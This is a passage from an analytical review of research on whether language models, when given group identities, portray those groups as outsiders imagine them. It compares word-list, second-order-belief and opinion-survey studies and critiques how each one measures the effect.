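Developers' tuning is one plausible reason for the difference. Cheng and colleagues point out that in the rating guidelines OpenAI had published for an earlier model, the criterion closest to stereotyping was whether a reply "denigrates a protected class", which praise for a Black woman's resilience does not do. They also suspect that tuning added some words, since GPT-3.5 used "independent" as a distinctive word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. If they are right, a model's portrayal could be an outsider's view with the insults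 removed, or much of it could come from the people who wrote and applied the guidelines; the word counts are consistent with both explanations.

The word lists are also a poor measure. GPT-3.5's portraits of White people contained more words from the *Black* list than its portraits of Black people did, because it often described White men as tall and athletic too. One GPT-4 portrait of a Black woman describes her "melanin-infused skin" and gravity-defying hair inherited from generations of strong Black women. A list built around words like "athletic" would miss most of that passage. Cheng and colleagues give this as their reason for developing a method that doesn't depend on a list.

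Another difficulty is that only one of the six prompts came from the 2022 study. Cheng and colleagues thought that prompt's instruction to convince the reader may have encouraged stereotypes, so they relied mainly on other wordings. Some of these asked the model to describe a person from the outside, such as "Imagine an Asian woman. Please describe her." An older version of GPT-3.5 answered this prompt in the first person, as a woman from "a land of rice fields, tea plantations and pagodas". The same model portrayed a White man as an office worker who plays tennis and has a wife and two children. Lutz and colleagues later tested how much differences in prompt wording matter.

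Probably few Asian American women would mention pagodas when introducing themselves. The contrast with the tennis player is the study's clearest sign of an outsider's view, but the prompt had asked for an outsider's view. Cheng and colleagues also found more stereotypes in this older model than in its successor, so the example shows the more severe case.

A better test would need no new participants. Cheng and colleagues had both the human texts and the models' portraits, and they published the portraits. For Black and White people, a researcher with both sets could take each portrait written in answer to the 2022 prompt and check whether the most similar human text is a self-description or an imitation.

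### A later audit with more people and more questions

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, repeated the comparison between models and self-descriptions with a broader set of groups and newer models. They recruited 141 Americans through Prolific and kept 126 after discarding suspect answers. The participants were 28 Black, 26 Asian, 23 White, 22 Native American and 21 Hispanic people, and 6 who were multiracial or of another race. Each answered six questions about themselves, their hopes for their personal life, their defining traits, their average day, their values and their skills, for a total of 756 texts.

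GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions in the role of these participants. Each model played each participant four times, given first only the person's race, then race and age, then gender as well, and finally a full profile that added occupation, nationality and relationship status. This made a total of 1,512 personas (126 people × 3 models × 4 levels of detail). All three models date from 2024, and the researchers collected the last answers in May 2025, so the results are not direct evidence about the models of 2026.

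Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used the same log-odds method as Cheng and colleagues, again with White people as the reference group. The table lists some of the words that distinguished each group in the models' texts and in the participants' own texts.

| Group | Distinctive words in the models' texts | Distinctive words in people's own texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Atlanta, resilience, jazz, uplift | skills, career, tech, friendly |
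| Native American | ancestor, land, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, expectations, kimchi | math, patient, anime, games |
| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, roots, arroz | technical, science, lord, god |

The models' Hispanic personas talked about their grandmothers ("abuela") and rice ("arroz"), while the real Hispanic participants stood out for words about technical work and religion. According to Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, terms such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" didn't occur in the human answers. The most characteristic words in people's texts included "work", "people", "time" and "family", and these hardly varied by race. The models' texts were also more cheerful. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment-scoring program gave the Hispanic personas an average of 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48.

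The Asian row of the table shows the risk of judging portrayals by stereotypes alone. Outsiders might use "math" and "anime" to stereotype Asian Americans, but here Asian Americans used these words themselves. The group had only 26 people, so one or two enthusiasts may account for "anime". A model that wrote about maths and anime would look stereotyped when checked against a word list, yet on this evidence it would be closer to the members' self-descriptions than a model that wrote about kimchi.

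### Variety within a group

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how much the texts within a group differed from one another, using the average cosine distance between their sentence embeddings. The average was 1.910 for texts written by people, 1.621 for texts from models given only a person's race, and 1.713 for texts from models given the full profile.

These numbers are too high to be plain averages of cosine distance, although the printed formula implies that they are. An average over many texts can't go much above 1, because the vectors for a large set of texts can't all point away from each other. Perhaps the researchers doubled the values. The order of the scores is still informative if they treated all the texts alike, but the size of the gaps between scores is hard to interpret.

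Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a prompt gives only a person's race, because the model gets the same description for all 28 Black participants, who differ in age, job, family and other ways. But the White participants' simulated counterparts came from equally bare prompts and were much more varied than the Black participants' counterparts.

| Group | Variety in models' texts, race-only prompt | Variety in people's texts |
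|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| Native American | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The participants' own scores are all close together, with White people's in the middle. The models therefore flattened every group, but flattened White people far less than the others. This is the audit's best finding, because a bare prompt can't explain why the models flattened some groups more than others.

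The audit's "novelty" score adds little to its variety score. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculate novelty from the gap between a group's variety and the variety of the whole collection, so a group whose texts are all alike will score high for that reason alone. Across the five groups in the table, novelty runs in exactly the reverse order to variety, from 0.334 for Native American personas down to 0.060 for White ones. They interpret high scores for the models as a sign that the models make racial groups too different from each other, but the word lists are much better evidence of that.

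The models also scored far higher than people on "complexity", which combines rare vocabulary with a wide spread of word meanings. This probably has little to do with identity. Participants were told to write at least 500 words per question in a survey that lasted up to half an hour and paid $5. Anyone who came near that target would have had little time to look for unusual words.

### Why the outsider's text is needed

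The prompts told the models to be, for instance, "a 32-year-old Black woman", while the participants were only asked to describe themselves. Naming a person's race in a request suggests that race is relevant to the reply. The 2022 study has the same imbalance, since it specified a race for the imagined descriptions but not for the self-descriptions. Some of the talk of heritage and roots may be a response to the mention of race, and real people might talk more about heritage if the question mentioned theirs. But this can't be the full explanation, because the prompts for White personas also named a race and produced "hiking", "husband" and "town" instead.

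Even with perfectly matched questions, the audit could show only that the models overuse identity markers and rely on tropes that group members rarely use about themselves. This would be evidence of exaggeration and flattening, but not of out-group misportrayal. Only one of the three studies collected new texts from outsiders.

| Study | Members describing themselves | Outsiders writing as members | Model texts |
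|---|---|---|---|
| Kambhatla and colleagues | Black and White Americans | Yes, in both directions | None |
| Cheng and colleagues | Reused from the 2022 study | Reused from the 2022 study, but with no test of which human texts the models' were closer to | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | 126 Americans of several races | None | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 |

The gap matters because stereotyped text can come from sources other than outsiders. A Hispanic novelist may write at length about her abuela's kitchen, and a Native American organisation may fill its website with ancestors and elders. In both cases group members are speaking for themselves, but in public and about their identity, unlike survey respondents describing an average day. A model that learned from such writing would produce the words in the audit's lists without having learned them from outsiders.

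Outsiders might produce the same words as GPT-4o. If asked to write as a Hispanic woman, many non-Hispanic Americans would probably mention a grandmother and salsa music. But they might also write about immigration, hard manual work or speaking Spanish at home, and their list might look nothing like GPT-4o's.

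## Experiments that measure what outsiders believe about a group

None of the self-portrait studies asked outsiders how they expected members of a group to answer and then compared a model's answers with those expectations. Psychologists call such an expectation a second-order belief, meaning a belief about what other people believe, feel or would answer. Questionnaires record these beliefs as numbers, so researchers can measure how far a model's answers shift from the group's own answers towards outsiders' expectations, and whether they match or overshoot those expectations.

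The design needs three averages for the same question on the same scale:

- m, the answer members give for themselves
- o, the answer outsiders think members give
- x, the answer the model gives as a member

The model's position between the two groups of people is then

r = (x − m) / (o − m).

If r is 0, the model answers as members do, and if r is 1, it answers as outsiders expect. Above 0.5, it is closer to the outsiders. A value well above 1 means the model exaggerates the outsiders' error, and a negative value means it errs in the opposite direction. The ratio is useful only when outsiders are clearly wrong, because dividing by a tiny gap between o and m makes r erratic.

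Values of r near 1 across many questions would confirm out-group misportrayal, provided that outsiders understate the group's distinctiveness on some of them. Otherwise, exaggeration could explain the match. Values near 0 on questions where outsiders are badly wrong would refute the claim, as would a model that regularly errs in the opposite direction from outsiders. If r varies widely from question to question, the model is inaccurate, but outsiders' beliefs don't explain its errors.

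### Republicans, Democrats and green products

For *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues collected all three numbers while testing whether Americans dislike the other party less after a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that plays one of its supporters. Before the conversation, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans answered six questions about environmentally friendly consumption on a scale from 1 to 5 and estimated how a typical supporter of the other party would answer. The researchers put the same six questions to the chatbots, which were GPT-4o with a short prompt to answer as a typical Republican or Democrat.

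| Party | Members' own answers (m) | Other party's estimate (o) | Bot's answers (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Democrats placed the average Republican on the unfavourable side of the scale's midpoint, when the average Republican was actually moderately favourable. Their error was 1.49 in Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers. Errors that large are rare in this kind of research. Republicans' error about Democrats was small, with a d of 0.24.

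The Republican bot erred in the same direction as the Democrats, but its r was only 0.41, so it was closer to real Republicans than to the Democrats' idea of them. The Democratic bot was greener than real Democrats, whereas Republicans thought Democrats were a little less green than they are. If the test is whether a bot is closer to outsiders' beliefs about a party than to its real members, neither bot misportrayed its party as outsiders do.

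Exaggeration explains both bots' scores. Real Democrats and Republicans were 0.42 points apart, while the bots were about 1.5 points apart, and each bot was further from the other party than real members of its own party were. The Democratic bot is more informative because outsiders understated what sets Democrats apart. A model that echoed outsiders would have scored about 3.96, but this bot scored 0.6 points higher. This result covers only one group on one topic, but it is evidence against the explanation that models echo outsiders.

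The measurement has two limitations. The researchers scored the bots from GPT-4o's answer probabilities, not from the conversations. For each question, they averaged the digits from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability GPT-4o gave each one, so a bot that put 60% on 3 and 40% on 4 would score 3.4. The bot may have represented Republicans better or worse than that over ten minutes of chat. The members also came from Prolific, and Republicans there may have greener views than other Republicans. If the true Republican average were 3.2, the bot would be almost exactly right, and Democrats' estimate would still be a full point too low.

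Democrats' estimates of Republicans were considerably more accurate after the conversations (d = 0.71), which also complicates the claim about misportrayal. This makes sense, since the bot's portrayal was 0.64 points from the truth and the Democrats' initial estimates were 1.57 points away. A portrayal can lean towards outsiders' view of a group and still be much more accurate than that view. GPT-4o was a useful guide to Republican opinion on this subject for a Democrat with no Republican friends, but a poor substitute for asking Republicans if a pollster could do so.

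Republicans' estimates also improved, though by less (d = 0.22), and this is harder to explain because the Democratic bot was further from real Democrats than the average Republican guess had been. Perhaps, despite that average, many Republicans had guessed far too low and could learn something even from a bot that was too green. This part of the study had no comparison group, and Lira Luttges and colleagues advise more caution about the gains in accuracy than about the gains in warmth, which they tested against control conversations about cats and dogs.

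### Members misjudge their own group too

The prompt may explain some of the bots' exaggeration. It asked for a *typical* Republican, whereas real Republicans answered as themselves. People also exaggerate when given the bots' instruction. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) had 2,212 Americans answer some parts of a questionnaire about moral values as themselves and other parts as a "typical liberal" or "typical conservative" would.

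Participants knew which way liberals and conservatives differ, but they exaggerated the size of the difference. Conservatives answering for themselves gave the moral relevance of harm an average rating of 3.43 on a six-point scale. When the whole sample answered as a typical conservative, the average was 2.46. Liberals underestimated conservatives' concern about harm the most (d = 1.50), followed by moderates (d = 0.79), but conservatives also underestimated it (d = 0.44).

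So a model that matches people's picture of a typical conservative may be matching a picture that conservatives share. To show that a model echoes outsiders in particular, researchers also need to measure what members think *other members* would answer, and the model's answers have to be closer to the outsiders' estimate than to the members' estimate. Lira Luttges and colleagues asked each party only about the other, so their data don't include members' estimates of their own party.

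There is some evidence that models follow second-order beliefs even when no group is involved. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared models with a large record of human decisions. When simulating or predicting people's choices, models including GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo kept closer to expected value theory than people actually did. This theory values an option by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. By that rule, an even chance of $100 is better than a certain $45, though many people would take the $45.

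People tend to assume that others are rational when they interpret others' behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the inferences models drew from someone else's decisions were highly correlated with the inferences people drew. They conclude that the models match how people expect others to act rather than how people act. Out-group misportrayal is similar in that the simulation follows beliefs about people instead of their behaviour. But here everyone who holds the mistaken belief belongs to the group it is about. Expected value is also a textbook method, so a model could have learned to apply it without learning what people believe about each other.

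### What a Republican sees in an inkblot

A model may do well on survey questions just by recalling what it has read, because the web is full of polls and commentary on them. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) instead used four Rorschach inkblots and eight pieces of abstract art, which have no agreed meaning. For each picture, participants named three objects, three concepts and a feeling that it brought to mind.

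In the first-order condition, 300 people gave their own associations. In the second-order condition, people predicted the associations of two contrasting groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, with 300 people for each of five pairs. GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a small open model from Meta, did both tasks. They received an identity prompt ("You are a Republican") for the first-order task and predicted each group's associations without role-playing for the second-order task.

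Zhao and colleagues then showed each set of seven associations to a model and asked which of the two groups it came from. Guessing would score 50%. A high score means that the sorting model could usually tell the two groups' associations apart. In the table, GPT-4o mini did the sorting.

| Source of the associations | Republican or Democrat | Man or woman | Extrovert or introvert | City or country | Morning or night person |
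|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, for themselves | 49.3% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 50.8% | 51.9% |
| People, predicting a group | 65.0% | 74.8% | 77.1% | 74.9% | 78.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, as a member | 50.5% | 50.9% | 77.3% | 55.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, predicting a group | 90.4% | 84.9% | 99.9% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
| Llama, as a member | 64.0% | 59.9% | 80.9% | 72.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama, predicting a group | 79.3% | 90.4% | 97.2% | 95.0% | 85.7% |

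Real Republicans and Democrats see much the same mixture of things in an inkblot, but people expect them to differ. If an identity prompt makes a model answer as people imagine a group, its answers should be about as easy to sort by group as people's predictions are. This was true of GPT-4o mini only for extroverts and introverts. When it answered as a Republican or a Democrat, or as a man or a woman, its answers were about as hard to sort as real people's. Llama's results were close to those for people's predictions for three of the five pairs of groups (politics, personality, and city or country), and these matches also held when Llama did the sorting.

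Two sets of answers can be equally easy to sort and have no words in common, so a matching percentage doesn't mean the content matches. When Zhao and colleagues mapped the associations with sentence embeddings, the models' answers lay in different regions from people's in both conditions, so what the models said about the pictures resembled neither what members said nor what people predicted members would say. They call the models' predictions "stereotype hallucination" because the predictions were extreme but didn't exaggerate anything people reported seeing.

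GPT-4o mini made sharply distinct predictions for Republicans and Democrats, but almost none of that difference appeared when it spoke as a Republican or a Democrat. So, at least with inkblots, an identity prompt can't be just another way of asking for the model's beliefs about a group. The results of the two tasks may be much closer on immigration or policing, where much has been written about what Republicans think.

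Three details of the experiment make the human figures less reliable than they look. The participants who made predictions had first read a false statement that research had found significant differences between the two groups, which probably made their predictions for the two groups differ more. The models received the same statement. Each participant made predictions about both groups, so the scores mix outsiders' beliefs with members' beliefs about their own side. The sorting model had no examples to learn from, so it could detect only differences it had already learned to associate with the two groups. If real Republicans and Democrats differed only in ways that match no stereotype, it would still have scored about 50%.

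One of the paper's stronger claims also goes beyond its data. According to the abstract, models kept hallucinating stereotypes even after fine-tuning on real participants' responses. The researchers actually put a participant's associations for three pictures into GPT-4o mini's prompt and had it predict the association for the fourth. The predictions were less varied than people's responses, which is flattening. But as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, predictions for members of opposite groups were nearly as similar as predictions for members of the same group, so the test gives little sign of stereotyping.

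Models' ratings of groups also differ from people's in more ordinary tasks. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, the models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than human raters did, and groups such as White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively. The average distance between human and model ratings was 1.5 to 2 times the study's baseline for variation within the human ratings. All five models also missed the study's threshold for equal accuracy across groups defined by race, disability, nationality, language or class.

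Each group combined several identities, so nearly every rater was an outsider to nearly every group. The models' ratings were therefore more extreme than ordinary outsiders' ratings, and the models again seem to exaggerate outsiders' views rather than echo them. But the raters may have softened their answers out of politeness, in which case the models could be closer to what people privately think. The ratings may even show the opposite pattern from the portraits that Cheng and colleagues collected, in which the models' stereotypes all sounded pleasant.

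### Partisans with a life story

In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) followed up on the finding of Wang and colleagues. They call a persona deeply bound if the model answers as a member of the group would, and shallowly bound if it answers as an outsider believes a member would. To tell the two apart, the researchers looked at partisans' mistakes about each other. Real Democrats overestimate how willing Republicans are to undermine democracy, and vice versa. A deeply bound Democratic persona should make the same mistake about Republicans.

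Kang and colleagues compared several ways of describing a person to a model. The simplest descriptions listed demographic facts, including party, in one of three formats. The richest was a long "backstory" in the form of an interview. To create each one, a model trained only to predict text answered open-ended questions about an invented person's life, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The researchers made some 40,000 backstories, averaging about 2,500 tokens, and matched them to real survey respondents by age, party and other characteristics. Five models without any further tuning then answered three existing surveys in these roles.

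One of the surveys, from Pew, measures hostility between the parties. For each party, Kang and colleagues calculated how much better its own supporters rate it than the other side does on traits such as honesty and intelligence. The gap among real people was about 1.6 for both parties. Personas made from demographic facts had gaps of 0.05 to 0.69, depending on the model and the format, while personas with backstories had gaps of 0.70 to 1.32.

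Backstories also helped on the survey about undermining democracy. The human gap was 0.445 for Democrats and 0.398 for Republicans. With backstories, the models produced gaps of 0.19 to 0.41 for Democrats and 0.16 to 0.37 for Republicans. But for two of the five models, the improvement for Republicans over the best demographic prompt was less than 0.01.

The remaining survey asked partisans how they thought the other side had rated each party, and compared their answers with the real ratings. People overestimate how extreme the other side's views are. For Republicans, the human gap was 1.18. Demographic prompts produced gaps ranging from −1.51, an error in the opposite direction, to 4.50, nearly four times the human gap. With backstories, four of the five models came within 0.2 of the human gap, and the fifth produced a gap more than twice as large as the human one.

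Richly described personas reproduce partisans' misperceptions better than bare labels do, but mostly still too weakly. Kang and colleagues attribute the simpler prompts' failure to shallow binding, but it isn't obvious that they are right. The last of the three surveys found that outsiders imagine partisans as more hostile than they are. A persona that echoed outsiders should therefore have shown a hostility gap above 1.6, and the gap for personas made from demographic facts was far smaller.

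These results may also have a more mundane explanation. Untuned models often answer questionnaires badly, and partly random answers pull every group's average towards the middle, which shrinks any gap between groups. A long interview transcript may help because it shows the model what kind of document it is continuing. Kang and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a tuned model, with written reflections on each persona by simulated experts. Its hostility gaps of 1.26 and 1.49 were close to the human ones, but their Cohen's d was around 3.7, compared with about 2.2 for humans. The simulated partisans disagreed with the other side about as much as real partisans do, but they disagreed far too little among themselves.

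### Speaking as a user of street language

Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, explicitly told models which side to speak for. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities. It borrows words such as *doekoe* ("money") from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the heritage languages of Moroccan families. Dutch people associate Straattaal with young, urban, working-class men from migrant families.

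The study used seven models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-30B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each answered with no stated perspective, as someone who considers themselves a user of Straattaal, and as someone who doesn't. In one task, the models assigned 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents to one of two names, only one of which suggested a migration background. Across the seven models, stereotypical pairings were least common when the models answered as Straattaal users, more common with no stated perspective, and most common when they answered as non-users.

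In the other task, models and people rated Straattaal and standard Dutch separately on six scales from 0 to 100, and the difference between the two ratings measured the strength of each stereotype. Compared with no instruction, the insider instruction reduced stereotyping by 12 points each for migration background and social class, 10 for age and 5 for gender. It raised the association with the Randstad, the urban west of the Netherlands, by 34 points.

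The largest change was in how positively the models rated Straattaal. When answering as insiders, all seven rated it above standard Dutch. The statistical tests for the other scales pool the models, so they don't show that the instruction worked in every one. Qwen3-30B was unusual in that its insider answers contradicted most of the stereotypes, while its other answers were roughly neutral.

A reduction in stereotyping would be good if real users of Straattaal stereotyped it less than other people do. The table compares the effect of being a user with the effect of telling a model to answer as one. Positive numbers mean that users, or models told to answer as users, gave more stereotypical answers. In the last row, positive numbers mean more negative answers.

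| Scale | Real users minus real non-users | Models as users minus models as non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Migration background | 10.0 | −13.2 |
| Social class | 4.9 | −13.5 |
| Age | 7.3 | −14.1 |
| Gender | 7.9 | −21.9 |
| Randstad | −11.0 | 40.8 |
| Negative evaluation | −20.8 | −68.1 |

On the first five scales, the difference between users and non-users runs in opposite directions for the models and for people. None of the five human differences is statistically significant, and the comparison included only 20 users and 42 non-users, so the safest reading is that the two groups hold much the same stereotypes. The models portrayed them as holding different ones. Oldenhof and colleagues note that the models' pattern fits earlier research, in which speakers of such varieties held milder stereotypes than outsiders, but their own participants didn't show it.

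The last row is the only one where people differed significantly. The models got the direction of that difference right but more than tripled its size. Participants overall rated Straattaal 44 points less favourably than standard Dutch. Users' ratings were 21 points more favourable than non-users', so on average users probably still preferred standard Dutch, whereas the models, speaking as users, preferred Straattaal.

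The human participants also did not divide clearly into insiders and outsiders. Of the 83 participants, 21 gave different answers at the start and end of the experiment when asked whether they used Straattaal, and the researchers left them out of the comparison. A model's portrayal of an insider is more clear-cut, showing pride in the variety and none of the usual stereotypes about it. This portrayal may reflect how outsiders imagine a Straattaal speaker, but the researchers did not ask non-users how they thought a speaker would answer.

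## Opinion surveys: where model answers miss each group

Opinion polls cover far more people than the Straattaal study did, and several studies from 2026 compare poll results with recent models' answers. These comparisons provide members' own answers and the model's, two of the three numbers in the ratio r, but pollsters rarely ask for the third, which is what outsiders expect members to say. The studies can therefore show how far a model's answers are from a group's own, and whether the model overstates or understates the differences between groups, but not whether it errs in the same direction as outsiders.

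### Less accurate than ignoring identity

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, gave identity prompts to three leading models and compared their answers with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. A researcher who ignored identity and assigned the survey's average answer to every group would have made smaller errors than the models did.

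Simulating each party's answers can produce a larger average error than assuming both parties answer alike. One example comes from Pew Research Center's attempt to reproduce its own surveys with Claude Opus 4.6. Pew asked whether it is bad for the country that some people have fortunes of a billion dollars or more. Among real Americans, 45% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans said yes (both figures include people who lean towards the party). The simulated figures were 86% and 9%, so the errors were 41 and 5 points, or 23 on average. If the parties are about the same size, the average for all partisans is 29.5%, and using that figure for both parties gives an error of 15.5 points for each. The simulation correctly had Democrats objecting more, but it greatly exaggerated the difference.

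The benchmark does have an unfair advantage, because it comes from the real survey, which a pollster who uses a model instead of people wouldn't have. A model can also lose to it while knowing exactly how groups differ. Let x and m be the model's and the real answer for one group, and X and M the corresponding averages for everyone. The model's error for the group then splits into two parts:

x − m = (X − M) + [(x − X) − (m − M)].

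The first part is an error about the whole public, and the second is an error about how this group differs from the rest. On Pew's question about India, the simulation was 58 points too high for Americans in general, so the first part alone would make it less accurate than the benchmark for almost any group. Only the second part shows much about how a model portrays one identity compared with another.

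Ratto found that the models compressed differences between groups on some topics, exaggerated them on others, and rarely identified which groups differ most. On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, the differences disappeared. Errors were also larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

### Pew's simulated panel

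Pew's evaluation gives a fuller picture of how large such errors are. Pew described one real panellist at a time, including the person's county, household income, union membership, religious attendance and votes in 2022 and 2024, whereas a bare identity prompt gives a model only one fact, such as "You are a Republican." The description also included 71 answers from an earlier survey, with views as specific as whether transgender athletes should compete on teams that don't match their sex at birth. Opus 4.6 then answered the questionnaire one question at a time, with its previous answers kept in the prompt. To get a figure for Republicans, Pew added up the weighted answers of all the simulated Republicans, as it would for real ones.

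Pew did this for 6,700 panellists in its January 2026 survey, 3,398 in March and 4,981 in April. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the simulated and the real results.

| Group | Average | January | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12.4 | 11.3 | 14.7 | 11.2 |
| White | 12.5 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 11.6 |
| Asian | 13.5 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 11.9 |
| Hispanic | 13.9 | 12.7 | 16.8 | 12.3 |
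| Black | 15.1 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| College graduates | 11.9 | 11.1 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| High school or less | 13.6 | 12.3 | 16.1 | 12.5 |
| Democrats | 13.6 | 12.2 | 16.7 | 11.9 |
| Republicans | 16.1 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 |

Most of the error is common to all groups. Model answers were off by 11.9 points even for college graduates, the group with the smallest error in the table, and the error for Black adults was only 2.6 points larger than for White adults.

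Republicans and Democrats, counting leaners, make up nearly the whole public, yet the simulation's error was smaller for the public than for either party. The errors for the two parties were therefore often in opposite directions and partly cancelled out, so the simulation got the distance between the parties wrong. The errors for men and women were 12.4 and 12.6 points, about the same as the public's, so they were mostly in the same direction.

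In the examples Pew gives, the simulated parties are usually too far apart or too uniform. More than 90% of simulated Republicans said police should be allowed to stop and search anyone who fits a suspect's general description, compared with 69% of real ones. The experiment on green products asked for a *typical* Republican or Democrat, but Pew did not, so that wording can't explain the errors here.

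### One question in detail

The choice of measure can change how much the simulation seems to have exaggerated. Pew's question about Israel is a good example because it had four possible answers.

| View of Israel | Very favourable | Somewhat favourable | Somewhat unfavourable | Very unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Republicans | 20% | 38% | 27% | 14% |
| Simulated Republicans | 18% | 77% | 4% | 0% |
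| Real Democrats | 3% | 14% | 37% | 44% |
| Simulated Democrats | 0% | 22% | 68% | 9% |

Among real respondents, a total of 58% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats have a favourable view, a gap of 41 points. Among simulated respondents, the figures are 95% and 22%, a gap of 73 points, which looks like severe exaggeration.

On a scale from 1 ("very unfavourable") to 4 ("very favourable"), real Republicans average 2.65 and real Democrats 1.76, a gap of 0.89. The simulated averages are 3.14 and 2.13, a gap of 1.01. By this measure, the simulation barely exaggerated the difference between the parties, but it made both friendlier to Israel than they are, by similar amounts.

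The two measures disagree because the simulated answers cluster in the middle of the scale. Real Democrats' most common answer was "very unfavourable", but few simulated Democrats chose it, so they were milder than the real ones. Nearly all the simulated Republicans gave slightly favourable answers, so the share with favourable views is close to 100%.

This clustering affects Americans of every kind. Pew found that 47% of its questions had at least one answer that no simulated respondent chose, while real respondents chose every answer at least once. For example, no simulated American reported sleeping four hours a night or less, though 5% of real ones did. An outsider's view of a group probably doesn't explain that gap.

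### Why the same method can exaggerate or compress

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, also simulated members of Pew's panel, using an older survey about economic inequality. Their models made groups look more alike than they are, the opposite of what Pew's typical examples showed. They tested eleven open models on 1,000 people from that survey and 1,513 Americans from an international survey about national identity. They also ran three commercial models on the Pew data, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5.

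The open models largely preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but they flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality, most sharply between religious and ethnic groups. Larger models had the same problem.

Part of the disagreement with Pew may come from how each study collected answers. Pew took one answer from each simulated person. Wang, Shan and Ku recorded the probability that an open model assigned to each possible answer, then averaged those probabilities across the group.

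Suppose a model gives every Republican a 60% chance of saying yes to a question and every Democrat a 45% chance. Averaging the probabilities produces a gap of 15 points. If the model instead always gives its most probable answer, all the Republicans say yes and all the Democrats say no, a gap of 100 points. If the real gap is 30 points, the first method understates it and the second overstates it, even though the model's underlying probabilities are the same.

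If the model always chose the most likely answer, that could explain some of Pew's results. Real Democrats split evenly, at 45% each, between calling billionaires' fortunes bad and calling them neither good nor bad, so a slight tilt in the model's probabilities could lead 86% of simulated Democrats to give the same answer. But this can't explain the World Cup result, because no simulated Hispanic adult gave the most common answer among real ones. Pew also found that 72% of simulated Hispanic adults thought it extremely important for schools to teach Spanish, compared with 32% of real ones. On these questions, the model's estimates of Hispanic Americans' views must have been wrong.

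Wang, Shan and Ku used mismatched information to test what a model's portrayal of a group is based on. Each prompt contained eight of a person's real answers to other questions, and in one condition these were paired with somebody else's demographic profile. The researchers then grouped the model's answers in two ways, by the person's real group and by the group named in the borrowed profile. More group differences appeared when they used the borrowed profile. So when a Democrat's opinions were paired with a Republican's profile, the label tended to influence how the model distinguished the parties more than the opinions did.

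This is what we would expect if an identity prompt calls up a stereotype of the group, and it is some of the best evidence in these surveys for that part of the outsider account. It doesn't show that the stereotype came from outsiders, since a model could learn the same one from Republicans describing Republicans.

Simulated people's views also seem to be too consistent. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, on 52 attitudes. A single underlying dimension, such as left to right, summarised the simulated people's answers substantially better than real people's. A real Republican may favour strict policing and dislike billionaires, but a simulated one is more likely to hold the whole set of views expected of Republicans. This could make the simulated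 parties too far apart on many questions at once, even if the model represented each party's average position roughly correctly.

### Errors in whose direction?

Exaggerated differences fit the outsider account, because people usually exaggerate how groups differ. They have overestimated how much liberals and conservatives differ in their moral values, and how much Republicans and Democrats differ in what they see in inkblots. But this is only weak support for the account, since the way a study collects answers can also produce exaggeration. The voter simulations in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) exaggerated the differences between men and women and between people with different levels of education. Claude's error never exceeded 3.1 points for voters as a whole but reached 10.8 for large groups, so a check on the overall result would have missed the group errors. Errors for racial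 groups were less stable, which makes them harder to attribute to a fixed stereotype of each race.

Models that understate the differences between groups fit the outsider account only if outsiders understate them too. Outsiders could do so, especially on questions about access to services. People who have never struggled to see a doctor may not realise how common this is among people with low incomes, and text they write could make the groups look alike. Outsiders are much less likely to underestimate differences in political attitudes, since people consistently exaggerate them. Where models understate differences in attitudes towards government and inequality, the outsider account needs evidence that outsiders do the same, and neither Ratto nor Wang, Shan and Ku report any.

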